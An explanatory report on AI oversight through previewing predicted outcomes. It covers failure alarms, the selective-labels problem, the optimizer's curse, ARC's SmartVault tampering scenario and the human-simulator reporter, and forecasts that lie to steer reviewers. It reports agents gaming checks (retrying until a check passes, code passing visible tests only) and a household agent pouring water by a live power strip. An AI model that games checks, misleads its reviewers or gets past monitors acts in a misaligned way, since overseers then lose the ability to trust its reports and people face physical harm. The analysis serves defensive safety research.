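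The FoMo-FD system monitors a surgical robot. Its world model learned only from successful demonstrations of four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot with synthetic tissue. The tests used 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones, and compared several alarm signals from the same world model.

| Alarm signal | Camera | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
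| FoMo-FD's score | On the robot's wrist | 306 of 320 (95.6%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| FoMo-FD's score | Fixed | 148 of 320 (46.2%) | 0 of 80 |
| Plain prediction error | On the robot's wrist | 63 of 320 (19.7%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| The model's own uncertainty | On the robot's wrist | 13 of 320 (4.1%) | 0 of 80 |

Plain prediction error did badly, probably because a successful movement can end in several slightly different states. The observed state is then often far from the single predicted one even when nothing is wrong, so the alarm threshold has to be set higher. FoMo-FD instead scores how unusual the observed state is among all the states that normally follow those movements. The choice of camera mattered just as much. When the robot held a needle insecurely, the alarm went off in 18 of 20 runs with the wrist camera and in none with the fixed camera.

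The 95.6% detection rate somewhat overstates the alarm's performance because the researchers caused 230 of the failures deliberately. The wrist camera's alarm detected 98.7% of those but 87.8% of the failures that occurred naturally. Over four training runs, detection averaged 93.4%, with 4.7% false alarms. The alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, which is too late to save a dropped needle but may be soon enough to stop the robot from continuing without it. FoMo-FD has no recovery procedure, so a team would have to add one.

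An alarm based on uncertainty can work before anything goes wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained several predictors and measured how much they disagreed about a proposed movement. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction, their filter treats the predicted future as a possible failure and steers the robot away from it.

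Measuring disagreement among several predictors can miss errors, because the predictors can agree and all be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors' disagreement hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle. Prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the area, and a filter based on that error steered the car clear of the obstacle.

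*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty with prediction error on a two-armed robot that handles data-centre cables. Uncertainty classified 92.0% of runs correctly and prediction error 87.9%, but the test had only 16 runs, so the difference may well be chance. The two signals are available at different times, so a system could use uncertainty to decide whether to start an action and prediction error to decide whether to continue.

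### What the record of approved actions leaves out

All these comparisons can be made only for actions that ran. Suppose a reviewer approves 900 of 1,000 proposed actions, and 9 of the 900 fail. The failure rate among approved actions is 1%, but the team can't tell from its records what the 100 blocked actions would have done. If all 100 would have failed, the reviewer caught 100 of 109 failing actions and blocked no good ones. If all 100 would have succeeded, the reviewer caught none of the 9 failing actions and blocked about 10% of the good ones.

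This is called the *selective labels* problem. In lending, for example, a bank learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it makes the loan. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often can't solve the problem. These corrections typically give more weight to approved cases that resemble the blocked ones, but if reviewers always block a certain kind of action, no approved cases resemble it.

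Running the blocked actions in a sandbox gives the most direct evidence of what they would have done. This takes computing time and a faithful copy of the environment, which exists for few robots or industrial plants. It also covers only the action tested, so the agent can still do harm later in the run.

Where a failure would do little harm, the team can run a random sample of the blocked actions. Suppose it runs 200 of 2,000 blocked actions and 60 succeed. It can then estimate that 30% of the blocked actions were false rejections, give or take about six percentage points. This also causes 140 failures that the reviewer had prevented. The sample must be random because reviewers who choose the cases will probably pick the ones they were least sure about.

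Evidence is easier to get from disagreement among reviewers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one person may approve a case that another would reject. If a team assigns proposals to strict and lenient reviewers at random, it will see the outcomes of some actions that the strict reviewers would have blocked, but it will still learn nothing about actions that everyone blocks.

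### How many clean cases justify trust

A team with a long record of successful actions will want to review fewer of them. The 3/*n* rule for testing a predictor applies here too, and it comes from a short calculation. Suppose *n* independent actions have all gone well. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

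(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*.

| Clean actions in a row | Highest failure rate still consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At 20 actions a day, reaching 3,000 takes 150 days. A single failure raises the number needed for a 1% bound from about 300 to about 470. The 25.9% figure for an agent with ten clean actions is an upper bound, not an estimate. The agent may fail far less often than that, but ten actions are too few to tell.

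The calculation assumes that the team would have noticed any failure. If an agent's errors went unnoticed, they would be counted as clean cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a report that there was none. Near-identical cases are also weaker evidence than varied ones, as in tests of a predictor.

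Another difficulty is that the record consists of actions a person has approved, while the team wants to know how often the agent would fail without that person (Taneja and Weber, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, 2026). If the reviewer has been catching bad proposals, a clean record is partly due to the reviewer.

Even a low failure rate per action can add up to many failures. Taneja and Weber calculate that at a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would include five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. A team that can tolerate one failure a year should therefore derive its acceptable rate per action from the number of actions it expects that year.

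### When the record no longer applies

The 3/*n* bound covers future actions only if they resemble the past ones. A robot's 300 clean grasps of upright bottles are very little evidence about how it will handle bottles lying on their side. Even turning a bottle slightly can make an otherwise reliable policy fail, as in the simulator test described earlier.

The agent can change as well. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists updates to an agent's model, prompt, tools and memory among the changes that can make its existing authority inappropriate. An upgraded model may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did reliably. In a plant, the equipment changes even when the software stays the same. Ward and colleagues warn that wear and sensor drift can make conformal thresholds inaccurate, so a reliable alarm may need recalibrating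 within months.

This method can't reliably assess the risk of rare disasters. Showing that an outcome happens less than once in a million actions would take about three million actions without it, or more than eight years at 1,000 a day. The agent would almost certainly change in that time, and a single failure might be unacceptable. A predictor could also build up a perfect record on low-stakes actions and then be wrong about a high-stakes one. For severe outcomes, a team needs protection that doesn't depend on the agent's record, such as independent interlocks or denying the agent the permissions it would need to cause them.

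### Widening and withdrawing authority

Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which makes OATS, a control system for software agents. OATS shows how a company can turn a record of approvals into authority, though it doesn't forecast consequences. It sorts each command into one of 33 classes, such as editing documentation or deleting data, and counts approvals separately for each class on each resource. After enough consecutive approvals, the agent may perform that class of action on that resource unattended. A rejection resets the count to zero. The agent can never earn this permission for thirteen of the classes, including destructive commands and access to passwords.

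In one test, an agent followed the instructions in 53 published add-ons, and OATS held or blocked 170 commands. Of these, 145 were ordinary shell commands, so letting ordinary shell commands run unattended would have removed 85% of the interruptions. Taneja and Weber calculate that, with a tolerance of 5%, allowing this should take 59 approvals in a row, well above the ten that they describe as a common rule.

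The reset is less strict than it looks because it gives the agent unlimited attempts. An agent whose proposals deserve rejection 5% of the time will eventually get 59 approvals in a row by luck, after an average of 392 reviews. At a rate of 10%, this takes about 5,000 reviews on average. Basing promotion on the whole record, including the rejections before the last reset, would make lucky promotions less likely.

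*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that an agent should gain authority over a skill only when there is evidence of its competence and a person records their authorisation, but should lose that authority automatically when the quality of its work falls. This makes sense where unnecessary review only wastes time. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) adds a limit on authority that the user sets in advance and that good performance cannot raise.

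In robotics, control can switch between policies within a single task. Cao and Bansal simulated an arm that carries a globe to a shelf past a vase. Their filter uses recent prediction errors to calculate a range of states that the arm might actually reach next, and evaluates the proposed movement by the worst of them. If that state is too dangerous, a fallback policy takes over and moves the arm away from the vase. The ordinary policy resumes once the danger has passed.

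The researchers also tested the filter on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When they fed the world model out-of-date images, the best competing filter rescued only half as many failing runs as theirs. In simulation, handing control to the fallback made the arm knock the vase over less often but leave more tasks unfinished, because the ordinary policy had not been trained to resume from wherever the fallback left the arm.

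A team that stops reviewing a class of action also stops collecting evidence about it. It can keep collecting evidence by previewing a random sample of those actions, perhaps one in 20, and checking their outcomes thoroughly. If the results get worse, or if the model or equipment changes, the team can go back to reviewing every action in the class while it builds a new record.

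## When plans are selected because their predictions look good

A predictor can pass every test and then be less trustworthy in use, even if it hasn't changed, because the actions it previews are chosen differently. Teams pick the test actions themselves. In use, a planner may preview hundreds of candidate plans and submit the one with the best preview. That plan may be the best, or the predictor may have overestimated it. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to come across one that the predictor overestimates, even if nobody intends to deceive the reviewer.

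### Two calculations

Suppose that a predictor has an optimism rate of 2%, so each bad plan has a 2% chance of a good preview. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* bad plans looks good is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

With 100 bad plans this is 87%, and it passes 50% at 35 plans.

The second calculation assumes that all the plans are equally good. The predictor scores each plan at its real value plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. Although each plan's score is right on average, the highest score is almost always too high, because it belongs to the plan with the most favourable error.

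| Plans compared | Chance that at least one looks good, if all are bad | Average overrating of the top plan, if all are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 |
| 10 | 18% | 1.5 units |
| 100 | 87% | 2.5 units |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3.2 units |

Decision analysts call this overestimation the *optimizer's curse*. Searching longer still gets the team a better plan, but if the plans' real values vary as much as the errors do, the real improvement is only half the predicted one. The top-scoring plan of 10 is then 1.1 units better than average, though its score is 2.2 units above average. For the top-scoring plan of 1,000, the figures are 2.3 and 4.6. Halving every score's difference from the average would correct the scores.

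That correction works only because the errors in the example are moderate and evenly spread. Suppose instead that one plan in 1,000 is harmful and the predictor scores every harmful plan above all the sound ones. A search through 10 plans would pick a harmful one 1% of the time, and a search through 1,000 would do so 63% of the time.

Both calculations also assume that the predictor's errors on different plans are independent. If the 100 bad plans are small variations on one idea, the predictor will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong, and the chance that at least one looks good will be much closer to 2% than to 87%. A search through very different plans gives the predictor more independent chances to be wrong.

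The mix of good and bad plans matters too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are good, and the predictor is right about all 10 but wrong about only 2% of the 990 bad ones. About 20 bad plans will then look good, so about two-thirds of the good-looking plans will be bad.

### Model exploitation

Researchers who build planners call it *model exploitation* when a search settles on actions that work only inside the model. For example, the small Sokoban model that Chung and colleagues trained predicted that a box would go through a wall. Random moves would rarely reveal this mistake, but a planner looking for the shortest solution could easily choose a route through the wall. Learned models also tend to be least accurate about actions unlike those in their training data, and a wide search tries many such actions.

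The best version of the robot model that Xu and colleagues repaired in 2026 still had an optimism rate of 30%. If a robot used that model to preview six failing plans, and the errors were independent, at least one plan would look successful 88% of the time. FOREWARN chooses among six plans, so even a search that small can turn up a failing plan that looks successful.

Cole and colleagues gave agents long engineering tasks in 2026, and a similar problem appeared. Some of the agents' code passed every check on the examples they had used to build it, then failed on hidden ones. An agent that revises its work until the checks pass is searching for work that passes them, so passing becomes weaker evidence that the work is sound.

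A team can measure how much model errors reduce a planner's performance by replacing the learned model with the real simulator and keeping the search the same. Alrasheed and colleagues did this in 2026 and found that model errors had almost no effect for distant targets. Their planner failed mainly because it scored each plan on only five imagined steps. A search can therefore choose bad plans even when its predictions are perfect, if the score measures the wrong thing.

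Model exploitation may range from negligible to severe depending on the system, and the optimism rate from the original test may be much too low for plans selected by the search. A team therefore has to measure the rate again on those plans, which it can do by running a sample of them in a safe environment and counting how many fail.

### Tool AI and the genie with a preview

The idea that people could stay safe by reviewing an AI system's predictions is older than the systems described so far. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised an organisation that was working on how to make superhuman AI safe. He argued that it had neglected the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*.

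In Karnofsky's account, an agent and a tool both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, based on a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it to a person, along with its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best, and the user can follow it or ask for another. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but saw no reason to expect it to trick the user.

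Tools and agents both select the highest-scoring action, so both overestimate how good that action is. The calculations above don't assume any deception, and whether a predictor could also gain from misleading the reviewer is a separate problem. The tool still has an advantage, because a person sees the plan before it runs and can compare it with alternatives.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, written on behalf of the institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) pointed out that no planner can examine every possible action in a complicated domain. Even route-finding programs take shortcuts in their search. The plan a tool suggests therefore depends on both what the user asked for and which plans its search method finds easily.

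Yudkowsky also doubted that people could understand the reports. A chess program's reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not check that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers could require plans to be understandable, but the program would then choose explanations partly for their effect on the listener. One reader of the debate imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells the patient that death is certain and near, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost.

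In the reply, Yudkowsky admits he has made little progress in stating precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions. The calculations suggest part of an answer. If the search keeps only plans whose previews meet the reviewer's standard, a reviewer who looks at the same previews will approve all of them, and the approval adds no protection. Approval helps when the reviewer applies a different standard or has other information. The Perseverance drivers improved Claude's route because they had ground-level photographs that Claude didn't have when it planned the route.

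Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses a similar arrangement in chapter 10. Bostrom calls an AI system a *genie* if it carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A genie with a preview would describe the important likely outcomes of a command and ask for confirmation before carrying it out. A *sovereign*, which has standing authority to pursue long-range goals, could offer the same preview.

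Bostrom later concludes that using a preview would be prudent on balance, but suggests giving the reviewer only a simple veto that can be used a few times before the whole project ends. He proposes this limit mainly to stop people from tailoring every detail of the future to their present tastes, but it also reduces the selection effect. A reviewer who can send back any number of plans becomes part of the search, and may approve the first plan whose faults don't appear in the preview.

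*Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, questions how much a preview could help if the genie misunderstands what people value. A summary of a complicated future has to leave out almost everything, so the genie would have to pick out the details people might object to. It could do this only if it recognised that a detail might matter and was merely unsure whether people would mind. This is a serious problem for plans that would reshape a society, but much less so for a robot that puts cups on shelves, because the team can list in advance most of what could go wrong.

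### The guarded diamond

A search can also find a disastrous plan when the forecast is entirely correct. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. ARC is a research organisation that studies how to make advanced AI safe.

The SmartVault protects a diamond with many sensors and machines that are too complicated for people to operate. A predictor takes the camera's recent images and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video the second model rates highly, and carries out those actions.

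Some action sequences keep thieves out, while others tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond, or let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. People can't follow the actions themselves, so they have to judge each sequence by its predicted video. A camera that has been tampered with will show a diamond on its pedestal, as the predictor forecast, so the team would find no error if it later compared the forecast with the recording.

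As the task gets harder, a search for plans that look good becomes more likely to select one that tampers with the camera. According to a comment on ARC's announcement of the report, protecting the diamond becomes more difficult as the threats become more sophisticated, while tampering stays about as difficult. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 tampers successfully. If one in ten protects the diamond, tampering accounts for about 0.1% of the plans that look good, but if only one in a million protects it, tampering accounts for 99%.

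If the tampering is good enough, looking more carefully at the predicted footage won't reveal it. But to predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this information *latent knowledge*, and the problem is how to get the predictor to report it.

### Why a reporter might repeat what people would believe

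An obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The team trains the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, including tampering that anyone would notice, and hopes it will answer just as honestly in cases that people can't judge.

At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. Christiano and colleagues call them the *direct translator* and the *human simulator*.

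The direct translator converts the predictor's internal description of the world into human terms. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the point that contains the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the building.

The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the predicted video. In the training cases, people's conclusions are correct, so the simulator and the translator give identical answers. After undetectable tampering, the simulator would answer that the diamond is safe, while the translator would answer that it is gone.

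The translator fits the training data no better than the simulator does. If people sometimes label a case wrongly, the simulator fits better, because it reproduces their mistakes. A team that selected plans with the simulator's help would still have a search that rewards tampering whenever people can't detect it.

### ARC's proposals and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would produce the direct translator in every case they could think of. They treated the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" tries to describe a plausible situation where it would fail. They rejected a method if the breaker found even one such situation.

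| Proposal | How it might help | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results | The operator knows about tampering that viewers would miss | The reporter could reason like a very thorough person, and still miss tampering that no person could understand |
| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding | People could label harder cases correctly | Training a predictor may produce knowledge far more cheaply than assistants can explain it |
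| Have people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best | People would no longer understand less than the predictor | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
| Penalise complicated reporters | A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, translating its concepts may be even more complicated |
| Penalise slow reporters | A translator could reuse the predictor's work | Simulating people's reasoning may be quick enough in the training cases |
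| Penalise use of results that the predictor computes late | The theft may be known before the final video | The predictor may establish that people will be fooled before it establishes the theft |
| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A translator fits one predictor, while a simulator needs only the video | A simulator could check for one particular predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
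| Penalise inconsistent answers across situations | A simulator might report tampering only where people could see it | A bad reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent |

The first proposal shows how the game works. Suppose that the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits one, and a viewer who has thought of only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated this viewer would disagree with the operator's label, so training would correct the reporter. But a reporter that checked for all 100 weaknesses would get every label right and still miss an attack based on a physical property of computer chips that people don't know about.

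In the counterexample to penalising late results, a thief first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody could notice. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera is compromised, it has enough information to determine what people will believe, but it may need much more calculation to determine whether the theft takes place. A penalty on late results would then favour a reporter that describes what people will believe over one that describes what happens.

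The authors found penalising slow reporters more promising than the proposals above it in the table, because they couldn't rule out that a well-chosen set of training cases would make simulation slow enough that training would favour the translator. They left this question for further research, but thought that penalising inconsistent answers as well would make the approach more plausible.

These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not how often it would. ARC studied the worst case because it feared that methods that work on today's systems might suddenly stop working on much more capable ones. A team with a warehouse robot may reasonably use a method that ARC rejected, if the team tests it for the failures they expect.

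### Where the problem stands

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress on the problem by the end of 2022, or at least to understand clearly why it was hard. A later review beneath ARC's announcement still described the problem as open. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) set out to explain in *Conditioning Predictive Models* how people could use predictive models safely without solving it.

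They agree that choosing actions directly by their predicted camera images would probably require some access to the predictor's latent knowledge. They therefore concentrate on other uses, such as having a model predict what a human researcher would write. Asking the predictor a more specific question doesn't avoid the difficulty. A team can ask what the world would be like if the camera showed a diamond tomorrow, but that condition also fits futures in which the camera has been compromised. The team has no way to ask what the world would be like if the diamond were really there.

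Some systems built since then contain something like a reporter. FOREWARN describes a world model's latent states in words, and DreamGuard turns them into hazard scores. Researchers could measure the accuracy of both systems because they could find out what had happened. The tests didn't show what either system would report about an outcome that fooled the people judging it. Reading a predictor's internal state is practical in 2026 for ordinary failures, but these results don't justify relying on it to expose tampering that people can't detect.

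### Limiting the search

Comparing fewer plans reduces the selection effect, but it also reduces the benefit of searching. In the earlier example with varying plans, comparing 10 plans instead of 1,000 reduces the average overrating from 2.3 units to 1.1, but the chosen plan's real advantage falls by the same amount. The smaller search makes more sense if a rare plan could do serious harm.

A short search can still achieve a lot if the candidates are good. Alrasheed and colleagues improved an existing robot policy by using their model to choose among only eight of the policy's proposals. Such proposals also tend to resemble the situations the predictor learned from, whereas an unrestricted search can consider plans that are very different from them.

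Limiting the number of candidate plans doesn't help much if the agent can keep resubmitting. Suppose a check wrongly approves 10% of bad plans and its errors are independent. An agent that submits four bad plans will get at least one approved 34% of the time. The household agent that Zhao and colleagues studied got past its check on the second attempt and poured water beside a live power strip.

Telling an agent which limit its refused plan crossed can help it find a safe plan, but it can also help it find one that passes the check without being safe. This makes it harder to judge whether a plan that passes is safe. A team should therefore count every candidate and revision as part of the search, and test the check on plans that passed only after a refusal.

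### Penalizing uncertainty

A planner can also subtract a penalty from the score of any plan whose outcome is uncertain:

adjusted score = predicted value − *λ* × uncertainty

The team chooses *λ*, which sets the size of the penalty for uncertainty. Suppose plan A has a predicted value of 5 and an uncertainty of 3, while plan B has a predicted value of 4 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With *λ* at 1, A scores 2 and B scores 3.5, so the planner picks B. The penalty discourages the planner from choosing actions that the predictor has little data on.

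If every plan is equally uncertain, the penalty lowers all the scores by the same amount and the same plan wins. The penalty can still help when approval requires a minimum score. In the calculation with 100 equally good plans, subtracting 2.5 from the winner's score would remove the average overrating.

The penalty works only if the predictor is uncertain when it is wrong. Disagreement among several predictors can fail to warn of an error, as it did for Cao and Bansal's simulated car on slippery ground. Searching over plans makes such cases more likely, because a planner that avoids uncertainty will favour plans about which the predictor is confident but wrong.

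In the SmartVault, the penalty could even make matters worse, because a tampered camera that always shows a diamond is much easier to predict than the outcome of a real struggle with thieves.

### Adding sensors or a second predictor

If the vault has several cameras, a plan has to look good on more than one of them. A second predictor can similarly check for forecasting errors. How much the extra cameras or the second predictor help depends heavily on whether the search for plans uses them.

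Suppose every candidate plan is bad and each of two checks wrongly accepts 2% of bad plans, independently of the other. The table gives the chance that the system approves a bad plan.

| Bad plans searched | One check, used in the search | Two checks, both used in the search | One check used in the search, the other applied once to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 33% | 2% |
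| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 98% | 2% |

When both checks guide the search, only one bad plan in 2,500 passes both. That helps a lot in a short search, but a long enough search will still find such a plan. If the second check is applied only to the winning plan, its error rate stays at 2% however long the search was, because the planner couldn't select for that check's mistakes.

This protection lasts only if a refusal ends the process. If the planner responds to each refusal by submitting its next-best plan, the second check also becomes part of the search. Once the planner has tried every plan whose predictions look good, the risk is the same as if both checks had guided the search from the start.

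Real checks also share errors, as did the models Kaddour and colleagues tested on software tasks. If a second predictor repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes, a search through 100 bad plans will get one approved about 69% of the time instead of 1.7%. The team should therefore test the second predictor on bad plans that the first one accepted. A faithful sandbox, where one exists, is usually a better second check because its errors are less likely to match the first predictor's.

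Extra sensors can help catch ordinary failures. Huang and colleagues, for example, could detect an insecurely held needle with a surgical robot's wrist camera but not with a fixed one. Christiano and colleagues also think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they object to relying on them because a sufficiently capable planner might find a way to fool them all. The owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

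A second predictor that forecasts the same camera doesn't help in the SmartVault. It would also predict that the video will show a diamond, and both predictions would be right. The second check has to use different evidence, such as the reading of a scale under the pedestal, and the planner must not use that reading when it ranks plans. The scale would detect a plan that only tampers with the camera, but not a fake of the right weight.

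## When the predictor gains from influencing the decision

A wide search can find plans that a predictor overrates even if the predictor isn't rewarded for overrating them. A different problem arises if the predictor benefits when the reviewer makes a particular decision. Its errors may then consistently push reviewers towards that decision, and a test of its accuracy may not reveal them.

### Influence, stake and foresight

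A predictor has a reason to mislead if its reports affect which action goes ahead (*influence*), its reward depends on that action (*stake*), and it can foresee how a report will change the decision (*foresight*). The reward may be a training signal or any measure developers use to choose which version of a model to keep.

| Predictor | Influence | Stake | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed simulator | Yes | No | No |
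| Model trained only on recorded data | In use, but not in training | Not in training, but possibly later | Possibly, if it is very capable |
| Language model trained on approval or task success | Yes | Yes | To some extent |

A fixed simulator runs the same equations whatever the reviewer will do with the result, so it can be badly wrong but can't shape its errors to influence the decision. The people who maintain it may have a stake, though. An engineer under pressure to get a plan approved could adjust the simulated friction until the plan passes, so a team should lock such settings before it sees the plans.

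When a model learns from recordings, each outcome has already happened, so no forecast can change it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), for example, describes language models trained on already resolved questions about news events. Such training doesn't reward the model for steering anyone, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will behave in use. Hubinger and colleagues have to assume that their predictor is *myopic*, meaning it makes each output the best available prediction instead of choosing early outputs that make later ones easier to predict.

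A predictor can also acquire a stake in the decision after training. If a team keeps whichever version of its predictor is most accurate on approved actions, it will tend to keep versions that steer reviewers towards easily predicted actions, because those versions look more accurate. This can happen without foresight, since selection alone favours steering. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists such selection among the ways a predictor could come to steer decisions. Another is that a model trained on historical data recognises, once in use, that its reports now have effects.

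A language model trained on approval gains most clearly from influencing the decision, because training directly rewards reports that win approval. A model trained on task success also gains if it can't complete the task without approval. This incentive matters most when the same model proposes the action and predicts its consequences, as Zhao and colleagues' agents did by default.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes payments that compensate human advisers when a decision goes against their own interest. To do the same for a language model, a team would have to know how strongly training had favoured approval, which is very hard to measure.

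### How a lie can improve the score

A predictor can have a stake in the decision even if it is rewarded only for accuracy. Suppose a reviewer must take one of two actions. Action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1. The reviewer takes the action with the higher forecast, and the team scores only the forecast for that action, by its squared error. For instance, if the predictor forecasts 0.6 and the action succeeds, the loss is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

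| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Expected loss | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.1 (honest) | A | 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.05 (false) | 0.1 (honest) | B | 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 | 10% |

The lie reduces the predictor's expected loss by more than half. The predictor isn't penalized for it, because A never runs and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was wrong. Its forecasts for B would also look well calibrated. Over 1,000 such decisions, it would forecast a 10% chance of success each time, and about 100 of the actions would succeed.

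Squared error is a *strictly proper* scoring rule, meaning that an honest probability gives the best expected score if the forecast can't affect what happens. For a single action with success probability *p* and a forecast *r*, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

Honesty removes the second term but not the first, which is the unavoidable loss from an uncertain outcome. A predictor that can influence the decision can reduce the first term by steering the reviewer towards an action with a more certain outcome, even one that is certain to fail. With two actions, this kind of lie lowers the predictor's expected loss whenever their success probabilities add up to less than 1. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts have no influence, and traces an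 explicit statement of this assumption to 1956.

In an approval scheme, the alternative to an action is often to do nothing. Whether the predictor gains by making actions look worse or better then depends on how the team scores blocked actions relative to approved ones. Suppose the reviewer approves any action with a forecast of at least 50%, and a blocked action scores zero. If the team only subtracts points for squared error, the predictor loses 0.24 points on average when action A is approved and none when it is blocked, so it gains by making A look bad, which can cause a false rejection. If the team instead awards one point minus the squared error for each approved action, the predictor gains by making bad actions look good, which can cause false approvals. Forecasting 50% for action B gets it approved and scores 0.75 points, while the honest forecast gets it blocked and scores zero.

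In 2010, Othman and Sandholm studied a decision-maker who always takes the action with the best forecast. As Hudson explains, they proved that if a scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, without favouring those the decision-maker prefers, it can't ensure both that a single predictor does best by being honest about the best action and that the decision-maker takes that action. In their example, two actions succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and a predictor scored by the logarithm of its forecast gains by getting the worse one chosen.

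A predictor may lie to bring about a more predictable outcome, but it may also lie to get paid for correcting an earlier forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company pays each expert for improving on the previous expert's forecast. The last expert agrees with the market that wind has a 2/5 chance of making a profit, but thinks solar's chance is 1/3 rather than the market's 2/3. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and pays the expert for correcting the solar forecast.

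Othman and Sandholm's result depends on specific conditions. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), ordinary scoring fails when the decision-maker always follows the advice and observes only the chosen action's outcome. Each of the main repairs changes one of these conditions or how the predictor earns its score. But *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes using market-like forecasts to make real decisions as generally hard.

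### Running some actions at random

Chen and colleagues have the decision-maker choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. They compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to mark, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and giving more weight to the ones less likely to be marked.

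Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. An honest predictor's expected loss is now

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.33

If the predictor reports A as 0.05, the reviewer takes A only 10% of the time, but the team multiplies the loss on those occasions by ten. The expected loss rises to 0.63, so the false report no longer benefits the predictor. Because the weights cancel the probabilities, the predictor can't reduce its loss by changing which action is more likely.

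Because the reviewer sometimes takes the worse action, the overall chance of success here falls from 60% to 55%. Taking the worse action only 1% of the time would make this drop smaller, but the team would then multiply a few scores by 100 and would need far more data to distinguish a good predictor from a lucky one.

Every action must have some chance of running, but no sensible team would agree to run one that might destroy a reactor. The team could exclude such actions, but a predictor could then avoid being scored on a harmless action by making it look dangerous. If a faithful sandbox is available, the team can run a random sample of blocked actions there instead. This makes deliberately false predictions about those actions harder to hide, and also helps the team estimate its false rejections.

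### Rewarding good outcomes as well as accuracy

Another fix is to reward the predictor when the chosen action succeeds. Suppose the team gives the predictor one point for a success and always subtracts the squared error of its forecast for the chosen action. If the predictor reports honestly, the reviewer chooses action A and the predictor earns an average of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 points. With the lie, the reviewer chooses B and the predictor averages only 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01.

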